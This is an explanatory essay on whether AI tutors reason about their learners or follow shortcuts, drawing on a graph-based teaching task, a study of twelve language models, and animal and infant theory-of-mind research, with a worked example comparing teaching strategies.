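# Tests for whether an AI teacher models its learner or relies on shortcuts

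## Does an AI teacher reason about its learner or follow a rule?

A teacher can decide what to tell or show a learner next by estimating what that learner knows and doesn't know, or by following a rule that has usually worked, without making such an estimate. Psychologists have studied both ways of teaching in people, and researchers now ask which better describes large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind most recent AI tutors. The question is hard to settle by watching a tutor at work, because both ways of teaching can lead to the same hint.

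Suppose a student solving 3(x + 2) = 15 writes 3x + 2 = 15 as the next line. Two tutors both reply that the 3 must multiply everything inside the bracket. The first tutor compared the student's line with the correct one and concluded that the student does not know how to expand a bracket. The second gives this reply to everyone who gets stuck on an equation with a bracket, because most of them need it. Nobody could tell the tutors apart from their replies to this student. The next student expands the bracket correctly, to 3x + 6 = 15, but then adds the 6 instead of subtracting it and writes 3x = 21. The first tutor now explains the subtraction, while the second repeats the advice about brackets, which this student doesn't need.

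The difference between reasoning about a learner and following a rule shows when the learner's trouble is not the usual one. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about human teachers. A teacher who works by rote may present the same information as an engaged one, but habits that work in familiar circumstances adapt poorly when circumstances change. In the paper's experiments, US adults watched a video of a teacher commenting on the projects of three groups of students. Viewers rated the teacher as more automatic when she gave all three groups identical comments than when she gave each group its own, and they thought less of rote teachers generally. They relied on variation from learner to learner, which a single hint cannot show. This cue is imperfect, as Bass and colleagues acknowledge, because three groups with the same problem may all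 need the same comment.

AI tutors already reach millions of students, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies. Twenty of the studies described a tutor with an explicit component for estimating what the student knows, and 14 of those 20 used the estimate to choose a later action. Only nine studies connected such an estimate, through the tutor's choices and an explicit teaching policy, to a measured outcome. In the 68 systems without such a component, any reasoning about the individual student would have to happen inside the language model, where researchers can't observe it directly.

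A *learner model* is a teacher's internal representation of what a particular learner knows, believes or will do, which the teacher uses to choose what to teach. *Mentalizing* means choosing actions by reasoning about another agent's knowledge, beliefs or goals, as the first tutor did. It draws on *theory of mind*, the general ability to attribute mental states to others and use those attributions to predict or influence their behaviour. A *heuristic* is a simple rule, such as "when there is a bracket, explain brackets", that picks an action from visible features of the task without representing the learner. Heuristics are one kind of *shortcut*, a rule of any complexity that gives right answers on familiar items for reasons that do not hold in general.

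Researchers have long disputed whether teaching requires mentalizing. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes the position of some developmental psychologists that nothing counts as teaching unless the teacher can represent what the learner thinks. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026) object in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* that this position confuses the purpose of teaching, which is to promote learning in others, with how a teacher achieves it. Some animals teach using fairly simple heuristics. If they are right, a language model could teach well without modeling its learner, so good teaching alone cannot show that it does.

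### The Graph Teaching task

To find out how a teacher chooses hints, researchers need a setting in which they know what the learner is missing and can calculate the best hint. Sevan Harootonian, Yael Niv, Tom Griffiths and Mark Ho developed one for their work on human teachers. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024) is an early report on that work.

In the Graph Teaching task, the learner travels through a graph, a set of circles joined by one-way connections called edges. Each circle is worth zero or more points. The learner starts at the top and moves straight or diagonally down until it reaches an end point, collecting the points of every circle on the way. It knows all the point values but only some of the edges. Using the edges it knows, it works out which route earns the most points and takes it.

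The teacher sees the whole graph, all the point values and the route the learner has just taken. It does not know which edges the learner knows, so it has to assume that the learner chose the best route it could. The teacher then reveals one edge, which the learner adds to what it knows before planning again. The teacher's aim is to make the new route score as many points as possible. The learner is a small program that always computes the best route available to it, but the experimenters do not tell the teacher this.

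In an example from the instructions, the graph has ten circles, numbered 0 to 9, and 17 edges, nine of which the learner knows. The learner goes from circle 0 to circle 1 (2 points), then to circle 5 (1 point) and circle 8 (1 point), for a total of 4. It doesn't know that an edge also leads from circle 5 to circle 7, which is worth 3 points. If the teacher reveals that edge, the learner will end at circle 7 instead and earn 6. Revealing the edge from 5 to 9 changes nothing, because circle 9 is worth nothing and the learner already knew the way there.

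A teacher who mentalizes can find the good hint by thinking about the learner's route. The learner moved from circle 5 to a circle worth 1 point, although a circle worth 3 points was just as close. A learner who was doing its best and knew about the better edge would have taken it, so this learner cannot have known about it. Researchers call this *inverse planning*, which means inferring what an agent knows or wants by finding the knowledge or goals that would make its observed actions the best ones.

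The *Bayes-Optimal Teacher* is a formal model of a teacher that reasons thoroughly about its learner. It considers the sets of edges the learner might know and keeps those that would make the observed route the best choice. It then calculates how much the learner would gain from being told about each edge, averaged over the remaining sets, and reveals the edge with the highest expected gain.

Two weaker versions leave out part of the inference. One rules out only the sets of edges that would have made the observed route impossible. It infers that the learner knows the edges on its route, but infers nothing from the better edge that the learner passed up. The other ignores the route and treats every state of knowledge as equally likely, so it gives the same advice to every learner on the same graph.

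The simplest serious alternative to modeling the learner is the *Reward Heuristic*, which reveals the edge whose two end points carry the most total reward. In the example, that is again the edge from 5 to 7, whose ends carry 1 and 3 points, more than those of any other edge. The rule therefore arrives at the ideal hint without using the learner's route, just as the second tutor did with the bracket. The researchers also defined a rule that prefers edges low in the graph, a rule that weighs depth and reward together, and two methods that treat the graph as a puzzle for the teacher to solve. One of these methods values an edge by the best route through it and the other by the average of all routes through it, regardless of what the learner knows.

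### How people teach in the task

The human study, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, appeared as a preprint in 2025. Niv Lab (2026), the Princeton group behind it, announced in July 2026 that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted it. The first experiment found clear differences between individuals, with some participants teaching in a way that fits mentalizing and others in a way that fits heuristics, which take less effort.

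The difference shows in how well people taught as well as in which edges they picked. The researchers give each choice a Teaching Score, which is the expected benefit of the edge the teacher revealed divided by the expected benefit of the best edge available. A perfect choice scores 1. People's average scores are bimodal, with most near one of two levels and relatively few in between, as you would expect from a mixture of mentalizers, who score high, and users of heuristics, who score lower. The 2024 report also found that the most effective teachers took account of what the learner knew, but it described people as blending the two approaches rather than forming two separate groups.

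A teacher whose behavior "fits mentalizing" makes the choices that mentalizing would predict, but may not have reached them that way. Two follow-up experiments give some further evidence that people do mentalize. They showed that people change their strategy with the environment, and that an exercise in guessing what the learner does not know makes them mentalize more. Effort plausibly explains the split, since working out what someone else knows is tiring and a rule that does nearly as well can be the sensible choice.

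### Twelve language models on the same graphs

In April 2026 the group, joined by Ilia Sucholutsky, published *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve language models on the task. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer models.

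The baseline experiment copied the first human experiment as closely as text allows. The models read the instructions and worked examples, then received each graph as a list of edges, a list of point values and the learner's route. They had no calculation tools. Each simulated teacher was one independent run of a model through the whole experiment, and most models contributed about 30 to 40 of them. A teacher completed 40 trials in random order, using the 20 graphs that people had seen and their mirror images. Its earlier trials stayed in the conversation, as a person would remember them, but it received no feedback on whether its advice had helped.

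Unlike human participants, these simulated teachers are not a sample of individuals. For eight of the twelve models, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero. Repeated runs of such a model differ mainly in the order of the graphs, so 30 runs are more like 30 sittings by one teacher than like 30 different people.

Teaching Scores barely changed over the 40 trials, which is unsurprising because the models received no feedback. The correlation between trial number and score stayed below 0.1 in absolute value for every model. The models either had their strategies before the task or took them from the instructions.

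The instructions give four examples of good advice, including the one above. In each, the recommended edges include one whose end points have the highest total, or tie for the highest. The examples would therefore have supported the wrong rule, "reveal the edge between the richest circles", and nothing in them would have corrected a model that had learned it.

Most models nevertheless did better than that. Their Teaching Scores were mostly in the upper range, near the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's and overlapping with those of the higher-scoring group of people. GPT-4o came closest to the human participants in average score and spread, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied more from run to run than most models.

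The researchers also tested whether models and humans found the same graphs hard by correlating each model's average scores on the 20 graphs with the human averages. Seven models correlated strongly with the human averages (about 0.76 to 0.89), two correlated moderately (about 0.46 to 0.56), and GPT-3.5 and Llama-4 Maverick showed no significant correlation. Harootonian and colleagues take the strong correlations as a sign that the models respond to the same features of a problem that make teaching harder or easier for people.

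That seems right, but it is weak evidence of mentalizing. A Bayes-Optimal Teacher that made no errors would score 1 on every graph, so its scores would not vary and could not correlate with human scores. The correlations reflect where models score below 1, and the human averages that the models' scores match include people who were using heuristics.

For more direct evidence, the researchers fitted all the rival strategies to each simulated teacher's choices and compared them using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes adjustable parameters. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher fit best for most models. Heuristics and puzzle-solving methods explained fewer of the simulated teachers than of the human ones, even among the simulated teachers with low scores. Different strategies best described different runs of o3-mini, Llama-4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so in this respect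 these four resembled the human group more than the other models did.

This makes the plain Reward Heuristic an unlikely explanation for most of the twelve models. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models may differ from people because they may not face the effort that pushes a person towards a rule of thumb. In a second experiment, prompts modelled on the exercise that had helped human teachers did not reliably improve the models' teaching.

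### Why the fit does not settle the question

In their discussion, Harootonian and colleagues caution that a close fit to a mentalizing model does not guarantee that a language model is inferring mental states as a person would. Heuristics can work very well, and on many trials they pick the same edge as the ideal teacher. They could also be more sophisticated than the Reward Heuristic. A language model might have learned a *high-capacity heuristic*, an elaborate mapping from routes and point values to hints that reproduces the ideal teacher's choices without representing what the learner knows.

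One rule in such a mapping might be to reveal the edge to a circle if the learner's route passed right beside it and it was worth more than the circle the learner went to. Unlike the Reward Heuristic, this rule depends on what the learner did, so different learners get different hints. It gives the ideal hint in the example, but it doesn't estimate what the learner knows. It will therefore go wrong when a learner knew the way to the more valuable circle and avoided it because the circles beyond it are worth little. With enough further rules to correct such failures, the mapping could agree with the Bayes-Optimal Teacher on nearly every graph that resembles the familiar ones.

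Cognitive scientists have reasons to take this possibility seriously. Earlier research cited by Harootonian and colleagues shows that some heuristics are equivalent to Bayesian inference under extreme starting assumptions. Other work concerns *amortized inference*, in which a learned mapping quickly gives an answer that would otherwise need a fresh calculation. An experienced teacher may be doing something similar when she no longer has to work out why a student made a common mistake.

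The 20 graphs of the baseline experiment cannot rule out such a mapping. Harootonian and colleagues propose three kinds of test that might. The first uses adversarial families of graphs, built so that shortcuts lead to bad hints. The second separates reward from information, so that the edge that looks most valuable is no longer the most informative one for the learner. The third changes the learner's policy, the rule it uses to turn knowledge into actions, to one unlike those the teacher has met before. For example, the learner might always step to the largest next reward without planning ahead. A teacher relying on familiar patterns would then misread the route.

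## What would count as a learner model

Before running any of these tests, a tester has to decide what a pass would show. The claim that an AI teacher models its learner could mean three different things, and evidence that is enough to establish the weakest meaning may give little support to the strongest.

The weakest claim is that the teacher's choices match those of a formal model that mentalizes. Harootonian and colleagues supported this claim for most of the twelve language models they tested. They used only the models' choices, which are enough because the claim does not concern how a teacher arrives at its hints. The claim still excludes simple rules whose choices differ, such as the Reward Heuristic, and lets people predict what the teacher will do on similar graphs.

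A stronger claim is that the teacher has a learner model, meaning an internal state that represents what the learner knows and that the teacher uses to choose hints, even in unfamiliar cases. In the Graph Teaching instructions, for example, a learner goes from circle 0 to circles 1, 5 and 8, passing up the 3 points at circle 7. A teacher that has worked out that this learner doesn't know about the edge from 5 to 7 can use that conclusion to pick a hint, and also to answer questions that a mapping from routes to hints doesn't cover. It can predict that the learner still won't step from 5 to 7 if circle 7's value rises to 10. It can also tell that the route gives no clue about whether the learner knows the edge from 5 to 9, because circle 9 is worth nothing and even a learner who knew the edge would have had no reason to take it.

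To support the claim that a teacher models its learner, a tester can ask the teacher for predictions about the learner, try it on new kinds of cases, or look inside the system for a state that represents the learner and alter it to see whether the hint changes. Asking for predictions is not enough on its own. In one condition of their second experiment, Harootonian and colleagues had the models mark three edges that the learner probably did not know before choosing a hint. The models tended to mark edges that the Bayes-Optimal Teacher also ranks as likely unknown, but their teaching did not reliably improve. So a language model can give a sensible estimate of a learner's knowledge when asked, but it may remain unclear whether the estimate guides its hints. Most of these models taught well without the extra step, so they may already have been using such an estimate, or they may not have needed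 one.

The strongest claim is that the teacher's process resembles human mentalizing. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher, run as a computer program, has a learner model but doesn't support this claim. It can check all 131,072 possible sets of known edges in the example graph against the route, which people surely don't do. Evidence of resemblance has to come from signs of human thinking, such as typical human errors or a shift to less demanding strategies when the work gets harder.

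*Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, May 2026) reports an example of such evidence. Simulated agents with a less demanding, "factive" strategy tended to make mistakes in the same cases as non-human primates and young children. Factive mindreading means tracking what others know without representing their false beliefs. The Graph Teaching task requires only factive mindreading, because its learner lacks some edges but never believes in an edge that does not exist. The student who turned 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2, by contrast, had a false belief about brackets. A language model could therefore pass every test on these graphs and still be unable to represent a misconception.

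For anyone choosing an AI tutor, the most important claim is that it has a learner model, because this affects how it will treat a student with an unusual difficulty. Whether it forms that model the way a person would is mainly a question for cognitive science.

### Why the line is hard to draw

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a given length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, and that the only intelligence here is the programmers'. Nobody could build the machine, because there are far too many conversations to store.

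A lookup table for Graph Teaching is much more practical. The example graph has 17 possible routes. If the starting circle is always worth nothing and each of the other nine is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, the points can be assigned in 262,144 ways, which makes about 4.5 million combinations of points and route. A programmer could run the Bayes-Optimal Teacher once on each combination and store the best hint. The table would give the same hints as that teacher on this graph without representing anything about the learner.

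The natural reply is that a finite table fails on cases it doesn't cover, while a computation can still handle them. If one circle is worth 4 points, or the graph gains an edge, the table has no entry, but the Bayes-Optimal Teacher can run the same computation. Someone could add entries to the table, but the number needed multiplies with every new circle, while the program stays the same length, although it runs more slowly. Each time a teacher succeeds on a new kind of case, a table therefore becomes a less believable explanation.

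This reply is reasonable, but it is harder to apply to a language model than to a table. A tester can read a table and see what is missing, but usually can't tell which cases were in a language model's training data. A learned mapping can also get a new case right because the case resembles old ones, and its accuracy may fall only gradually as the resemblance weakens. So how far a test departs from the familiar cases, and in which direction, matters more than whether the exact item is new.

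Another difficulty comes from amortized inference, in which a learned mapping replaces a fresh calculation. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014), Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman proposed that people reuse the computation from one inference in later problems. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found signs of such reuse in *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), where people's answers to a question changed depending on a related question they had just answered.

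Whether an amortized teacher has a learner model depends on which step it has learned to do quickly. If it quickly estimates what the learner knows from the learner's route, then uses that estimate to work out the best hint, it has a learner model even though it does no lengthy inverse planning. If it goes directly from the route to the hint, it is a high-capacity heuristic. On familiar graphs, the two teachers could give the same hints at the same speed. A tester could separate them by letting the learner travel under one set of point values, then announcing new values for the next trip. The first teacher can combine its estimate with the new values, while the second has only learned what to reveal when the values stay the same.

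Even heuristics and Bayesian inference are not sharply distinct. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, 2018) examines two well-known heuristics. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. *Take-the-best* decides by the single most reliable cue that distinguishes the options. The paper proves that both are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely strong priors, meaning starting assumptions so firm that the data can hardly move them. As the prior weakens, the heuristics gradually turn into ordinary regression, which uses all the data. In the paper's simulations, priors of intermediate strength performed best.

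The tutor who explains brackets to everyone fits this description, as a Bayesian who is completely certain in advance that any student stuck on such an equation cannot expand a bracket. Nothing the student writes can change that belief, so the tutor always gives the same hint. Calling a teacher Bayesian therefore does not show that it responds to its learner. A tester needs to know how much, if at all, evidence about the learner changes the teacher's estimate.

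### The same dispute about apes and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants have faced this problem for decades, since their subjects can't explain their choices. (AI researchers have made a similar division, proposing that OpenAI's o3 has an associative rather than a causal style of theory of mind.) In one common test, an actor watches someone hide an object in one of two boxes and then leaves. While the actor is gone, the object is moved and then removed. When the actor returns, researchers record which box the subject looks at in anticipation.

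In experiments, infants and apes have looked at the box where an actor last saw an object, although they knew it was no longer there. They would do this if they were attributing a false belief to the actor, which psychologists call mindreading. They would also do it if they were *behaviour-reading*, which means using a rule about what people do, such as "people search for things where they last saw them".

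In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to separate them, now known as the goggles test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes its logic. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours. Both pairs look equally opaque from the outside, but the animal can see through only one. Later it watches someone else put on one of the pairs. It has never seen anybody act while wearing these goggles, so it cannot have learned a rule about how their wearers behave, and it can tell what the wearer sees only by applying its own experience to them.

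In 2008 Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran a version with 18-month-olds and blindfolds. Infants who had found that they could see through a trick blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who knew only ordinary blindfolds did. In 2011 other psychologists combined the blindfolds with the hidden-object test. They gave 18 infants experience with an opaque blindfold and 18 with a trick one, then showed them all a video in which an actor put on a blindfold while a puppet took a toy out of a box. Of the infants who knew the blindfold as opaque, 14 looked first to the side where the toy had been, as if they expected the actor to search there. Only six of the others did. Both groups saw the same video, so its content could not explain the difference.

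Chimpanzees gave mixed results. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, let them find out which of two objects they could see through, then had a human experimenter use the objects. In one task the objects were masks, and the chimpanzees followed the experimenter's gaze equally often whichever mask she wore. In another they were lids on boxes of food, and the chimpanzees preferred to steal from the box whose lid the experimenter could not see through. Apes may be more motivated to consider what someone sees when competing for food.

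*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) describes the most elaborate ape version. Half of the 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans were shown a cloth-covered screen that they could see through from close up, and half were shown an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go into a box and went behind the screen. While he was there, a character in an ape costume moved the object and took it away. When the actor came back and reached out between the two boxes, the apes who had been shown the opaque screen looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. The other apes had no clear preference.

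This result is not very strong. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and there was no difference in which box they looked at first. The difference in looking time would come up about once in 30 experiments if the apes' experience had no effect. Attempts to replicate this form of the hidden-object test in humans have mostly failed, although Kano and colleagues replicated their own earlier finding with apes.

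Dogs failed the test when Lonardo and colleagues tried it. They put a transparent screen in one tunnel and an opaque screen in another, and let 32 pet dogs discover which was which. When the dogs wanted to see what the experimenter was doing, 23 of them went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, so they had evidently learned about the screens. But when the experimenter looked down a tunnel towards a bucket, the dogs followed her gaze just as much if the screen blocked her view. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs showed no preference for stealing forbidden food from the place that the experimenter could not see. Without the check on what the dogs had learned, it would be unclear whether they had forgotten the screens or had failed to apply what they knew to the experimenter. The researchers allow that the dogs may have had no reason to care what she could see, since they could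 eat both pieces of food and nobody stopped them.

### What the sceptics reply

Heyes herself was not convinced by the infant results. She suggested that infants with the trick blindfold may have found the blindfold in the video less distracting and so been more likely to notice the toy's removal. Kano and colleagues checked for this in their apes and found that the two groups paid equal attention to the object's movements and to the screen. Heyes also worried that infants might recognize the cloth from home or notice differences in how the experimenter handled the two blindfolds. The ape study used unfamiliar cloth, and the same experimenter performed the same actions for both groups.

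A more basic objection is that an ape could pass the goggles test without any idea of seeing. It might learn that a screen blocks the line between its eyes and an object, which is a fact about geometry. It could then apply a familiar rule, that people search for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues accept that this is possible. Following Meltzoff and Brooks, they answer that even this ape has learned how a screen affects its own view and applied that to someone else. The plain rule that people search where they last saw something cannot explain the results, because the two groups saw the actor do the same things.

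This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of another mind the ape represents. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed a minimal form of mindreading that tracks where someone last encountered an object without representing beliefs. This would be enough to explain the results of every experiment described here, but it should fail when someone has a false belief about what an object is rather than where it is.

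Apes can also seem to take another's perspective because they share its preferences. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees avoided a food stick that looked longer from a competitor's side, as if they expected the competitor to take it. But they found that stick more attractive themselves, so they may have assumed the competitor wanted what they wanted. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove this preference, the effect disappeared. An AI teacher could make a similar mistake by treating its own difficulties with a problem as the learner's.

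Heyes's wider alternative is *submentalizing*, in which general processes such as attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. These processes work the same way on people and on objects. Much of the argument concerns a task in which adults count the dots on the walls of a room while a human figure, or avatar, stands in the middle facing one wall. People take about 50 milliseconds longer to report how many dots they can see themselves when the avatar faces a different number. *Submentalizing* (Gardner and Thorn, 2024), a review of the evidence, reports that the same effect appears when an arrow replaces the avatar, and that even the direction of a desk fan can produce it. The avatar may therefore slow people down just by drawing their attention to one side, rather than by making them automatically take its perspective.

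Experiments using a goggles version of the dot task with adults have produced conflicting results on whether it matters if the avatar can see. Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the influence of attention by showing the room first and asking about the number of dots afterwards. This weakened the effects on response time for both avatars and arrows. People still made more errors when the avatar's view differed from their own, but only if the task required them to switch between the two perspectives. Gardner and Thorn attribute these errors to the general effort of choosing between competing tasks, and see no need for a separate mindreading process.

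Submentalizing explanations can fail tests too. *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* examines Heyes's explanation of an experiment by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues, in which adults responded to a ball as soon as they saw it behind a falling screen. They were faster when a cartoon Smurf falsely expected the ball to be there than when neither they nor the Smurf expected it. Heyes proposed that the Smurf's return made people forget that the ball had left. If so, it should also have made them forget a ball that had come back while the Smurf was away, and slowed their responses, but their responses were not slower. Heyes's explanation could be tested this way because it named a specific process rather than appealing to "some simpler process". Someone who suspects that an AI teacher relies on shortcuts should likewise specify a shortcut and work out where it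 would fail.

The goggles test suggests an experiment for language models. The model could first play the learner, travelling through a graph with a red map and then with a blue one, and find that the blue map leaves out every edge into circle 7. It would then teach a learner who had used the blue map. Its training could not have linked blue maps to particular hints, so it would have to use what it had found out about the map to infer what the learner knows. A version of the line-of-sight objection would still apply, since the model might represent only which edges are on the map and not what the learner knows. That difference may not matter much for a tutor, as long as the estimate is specific to this learner and still leads to the right hint when the graph or the points change.

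### Teaching without theory of mind

Evidence from other animals supports the view that teaching need not involve mentalizing. Biologists define teaching by its effect. An experienced animal teaches when it changes its behaviour around a naive one, at some disadvantage or without immediate benefit to itself, and the naive one learns more easily. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, meerkats, ants and several kinds of bird meet this definition.

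Adult meerkats normally match their teaching closely to their pups' progress by following a simple rule. They bring the pups scorpions, mostly dead or disabled ones at first and live ones as the pups grow older. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe found in 2006 that the adults choose prey according to the pups' begging calls, which change with age. The researchers misled adults into bringing young pups more live prey by playing recordings of older pups' calls.

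Human children gradually come to use more than such cues. Three-year-olds who have taught a game tend to take their own teaching as proof that the other child has learned it: "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" Four- and five-year-olds look at how well the other child plays and can infer from mistakes what that child knows. These changes accompany a growing understanding of false beliefs. Heyes, who wrote *The cultural evolution of teaching* with Eva Brandl and Ruth Mace, regards mindreading as one of several components that children assemble into an ability to teach. Others include spotting errors, keeping track of a learner's progress and resisting the urge to take over.

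In their 2026 review, Lomas and colleagues compare teachers by how flexible they are and how sensitive they are to their pupils' needs, then ask which mechanisms could produce these traits. The approach suits AI tutors because it allows for partial success. A tutor might use a learner model to decide what to teach and a fixed rule to decide how to explain it, so a test of one decision would reveal little about the other.

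## Write down the rival strategies and find where they disagree

A tester who suspects a shortcut has to state it precisely enough to calculate which hint it would produce on any item. Harootonian and colleagues did this by expressing every strategy they considered as a *utility*, a number for each edge that the teacher could reveal. The strategies differ only in how they calculate this number, so a tester can compare them before any teacher has seen the items. On many items, several strategies give the highest number to the same edge, so a tester cannot use those items to tell the strategies apart.

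### The formulas

The Bayes-Optimal Teacher first works out which edges the learner might know. Let $T_L$ stand for one possible set of known edges and $\zeta$ (the Greek letter zeta) for the route the learner took. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each set in the light of the route:

$$P(T_L \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid T_L)\,P(T_L)}{\sum_{T'} P(\zeta \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

$P(T_L)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the set before the learner moved. The study used a flat prior, which makes every set equally probable. $P(\zeta \mid T_L)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that a learner with this knowledge would take this route. For a learner that always takes its best route, the likelihood is 1 if $\zeta$ is the single best route it knows and 0 if it knows a better one. The left side is the *posterior*.

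The same three ingredients work for inferring what someone wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes an agent that walks away from an open Chinese restaurant until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to eat Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The detour makes sense only if the agent likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Asked directly for the agent's preferences, GPT-4o gave this ordering a probability of 1.2%. When the researchers had it judge how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses, and combined the judgements by Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4%. A language model may therefore be able to supply the parts of an inference about someone but need help combining them.

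Once it has a posterior, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher calculates the teaching utility of each edge $x$:

$$U(x) = \sum_{T_L} P(T_L \mid \zeta)\,\bigl[V(T_L \cup \{x\}) - V(T_L)\bigr]$$

$V(T_L)$ is the number of points on the best route that a learner with knowledge $T_L$ can plan from the start. The bracketed term is the learner's gain from adding $x$ to what it knows, and the sum averages this gain over everything the learner might know.

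Real teachers don't always pick the edge with the highest utility, so every strategy also needs a rule for turning utilities into choices. The study used the *softmax* rule:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the teacher follows the strategy. When $\beta$ is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always reveals the best edge. The researchers estimated $\beta$ separately for each simulated teacher.

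In the same notation, the Teaching Score is:

$$\text{Teaching Score} = \frac{U_{\text{BOT}}(\text{edge revealed})}{\max_{x} U_{\text{BOT}}(x)}$$

Both utilities come from the Bayes-Optimal Teacher (BOT), so a high Teaching Score and a close fit to that model are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Five edges, worked by hand

A graph much smaller than the study's is enough to show where the strategies disagree. The learner starts at S, and the graph has five edges: S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D and B→E. S is worth 0 points, A 1, B 2, C 1, D 4 and E 7. The learner went S→A→C and earned 2 points.

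The learner must know S→A and A→C. It may or may not know each of the other three edges, so there are eight possible sets. A learner that plans its best route cannot know A→D, because S→A→D earns 5 points. It also cannot know both S→B and B→E, because S→B→E earns 9. It could know just one of them, because a route must finish at an end point, which B is not, and a learner that knows only B→E can't reach B. That leaves three sets, in which the learner knows neither edge, only S→B, or only B→E. With a flat prior, each has a probability of one third.

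Revealing A→D raises the learner's total from 2 to 5 in all three cases, so its utility is 3. Revealing S→B helps only if the learner already knows B→E. In that case, which has a one-in-three chance, the learner gains 7 points, so the utility is 7/3, or about 2.33. Revealing B→E has the same utility because it helps only if the learner already knows S→B. Revealing S→A or A→C has zero utility because the learner already knows both. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher therefore reveals A→D.

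The Reward Heuristic scores B→E at 9 (2 + 7) and A→D at 5 (1 + 4), so it reveals B→E. That edge leads to the richest circle, but the learner probably still can't get there. The hint nevertheless gets a Teaching Score of 0.78 (7/3 divided by 3), so a teacher can get more than three quarters of the available benefit on this item without looking at the learner's route.

The two weaker Bayesian models make different mistakes. The one without inverse planning keeps all eight sets because the learner's route was possible under each. A→D gains 3 points in three of the eight sets, for a utility of 1.125. It gains nothing in the other five, because the learner would already know A→D in four of them and would already have the better route through B in the last. S→B and B→E each gain 7 points in one set and 4 in another, for a utility of 1.375. The model ranks both above A→D because it infers nothing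 from the learner's failure to go to D.

The prior-only model averages over all 32 sets of edges, including those that make the learner's route impossible. If a learner with no complete route earns nothing, S→B and B→E each have a utility of 1.875, S→A has 1.125 and A→D has 0.75. The model thus gives S→A, an edge the learner has just used, a higher utility than A→D, the hint that is sure to help.

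The Depth heuristic ranks A→C, A→D and B→E equally because they are equally low in the graph. Reward plus Depth scores each edge by a weighted sum of its reward and its depth. The researchers estimate the weights from the teacher's choices. If both weights are positive, a teacher using this strategy reveals B→E.

The two remaining methods treat the graph as a puzzle. The Q-value model, whose name comes from reinforcement learning, scores an edge by the points a player would earn by taking it and then following the best route. It gives S→B 9, B→E 7, S→A 5 and A→D 4. The path-average model gives A→D 5 and gives S→B and B→E 9 each, because the only complete route through them totals 9.

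### Vary one reward and look for the switch

Of these eight strategies, only the Bayes-Optimal Teacher definitely reveals A→D. But a single A→D choice is weak evidence for that strategy, since a teacher choosing at random would do the same one time in five. A tester can learn more by presenting the graph repeatedly with different values for E. The table gives each strategy's preferred hint for four of these values.

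| Strategy | E = 2 | E = 5 | E = 7 | E = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Optimal Teacher | A→D | A→D | A→D | S→B or B→E |
| No inverse planning | A→D | A→D | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Prior only | S→A | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Reward Heuristic; Reward plus Depth | A→D | B→E | B→E | B→E |
| Path average | A→D | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Q-value | S→A | S→B | S→B | S→B |
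| Depth | A→C, A→D or B→E | A→C, A→D or B→E | A→C, A→D or B→E | A→C, A→D or B→E |

The Reward Heuristic stops choosing A→D once E is worth more than 3 points, the model without inverse planning once E is worth more than 6, and the Bayes-Optimal Teacher once E is worth more than 9. Under the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's inference, revealing S→B or B→E has a one-in-three chance of gaining the learner E's full value, while A→D always gains 3, so revealing S→B or B→E has the higher expected gain when a third of E's value exceeds 3.

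A switch at E = 9 is better evidence than any number of A→D choices at one value of E, because the switch point depends on how the teacher weighs a large but uncertain gain against a small, certain one. A teacher that always chose A→D would never switch, and one that favored rich circles would switch too early.

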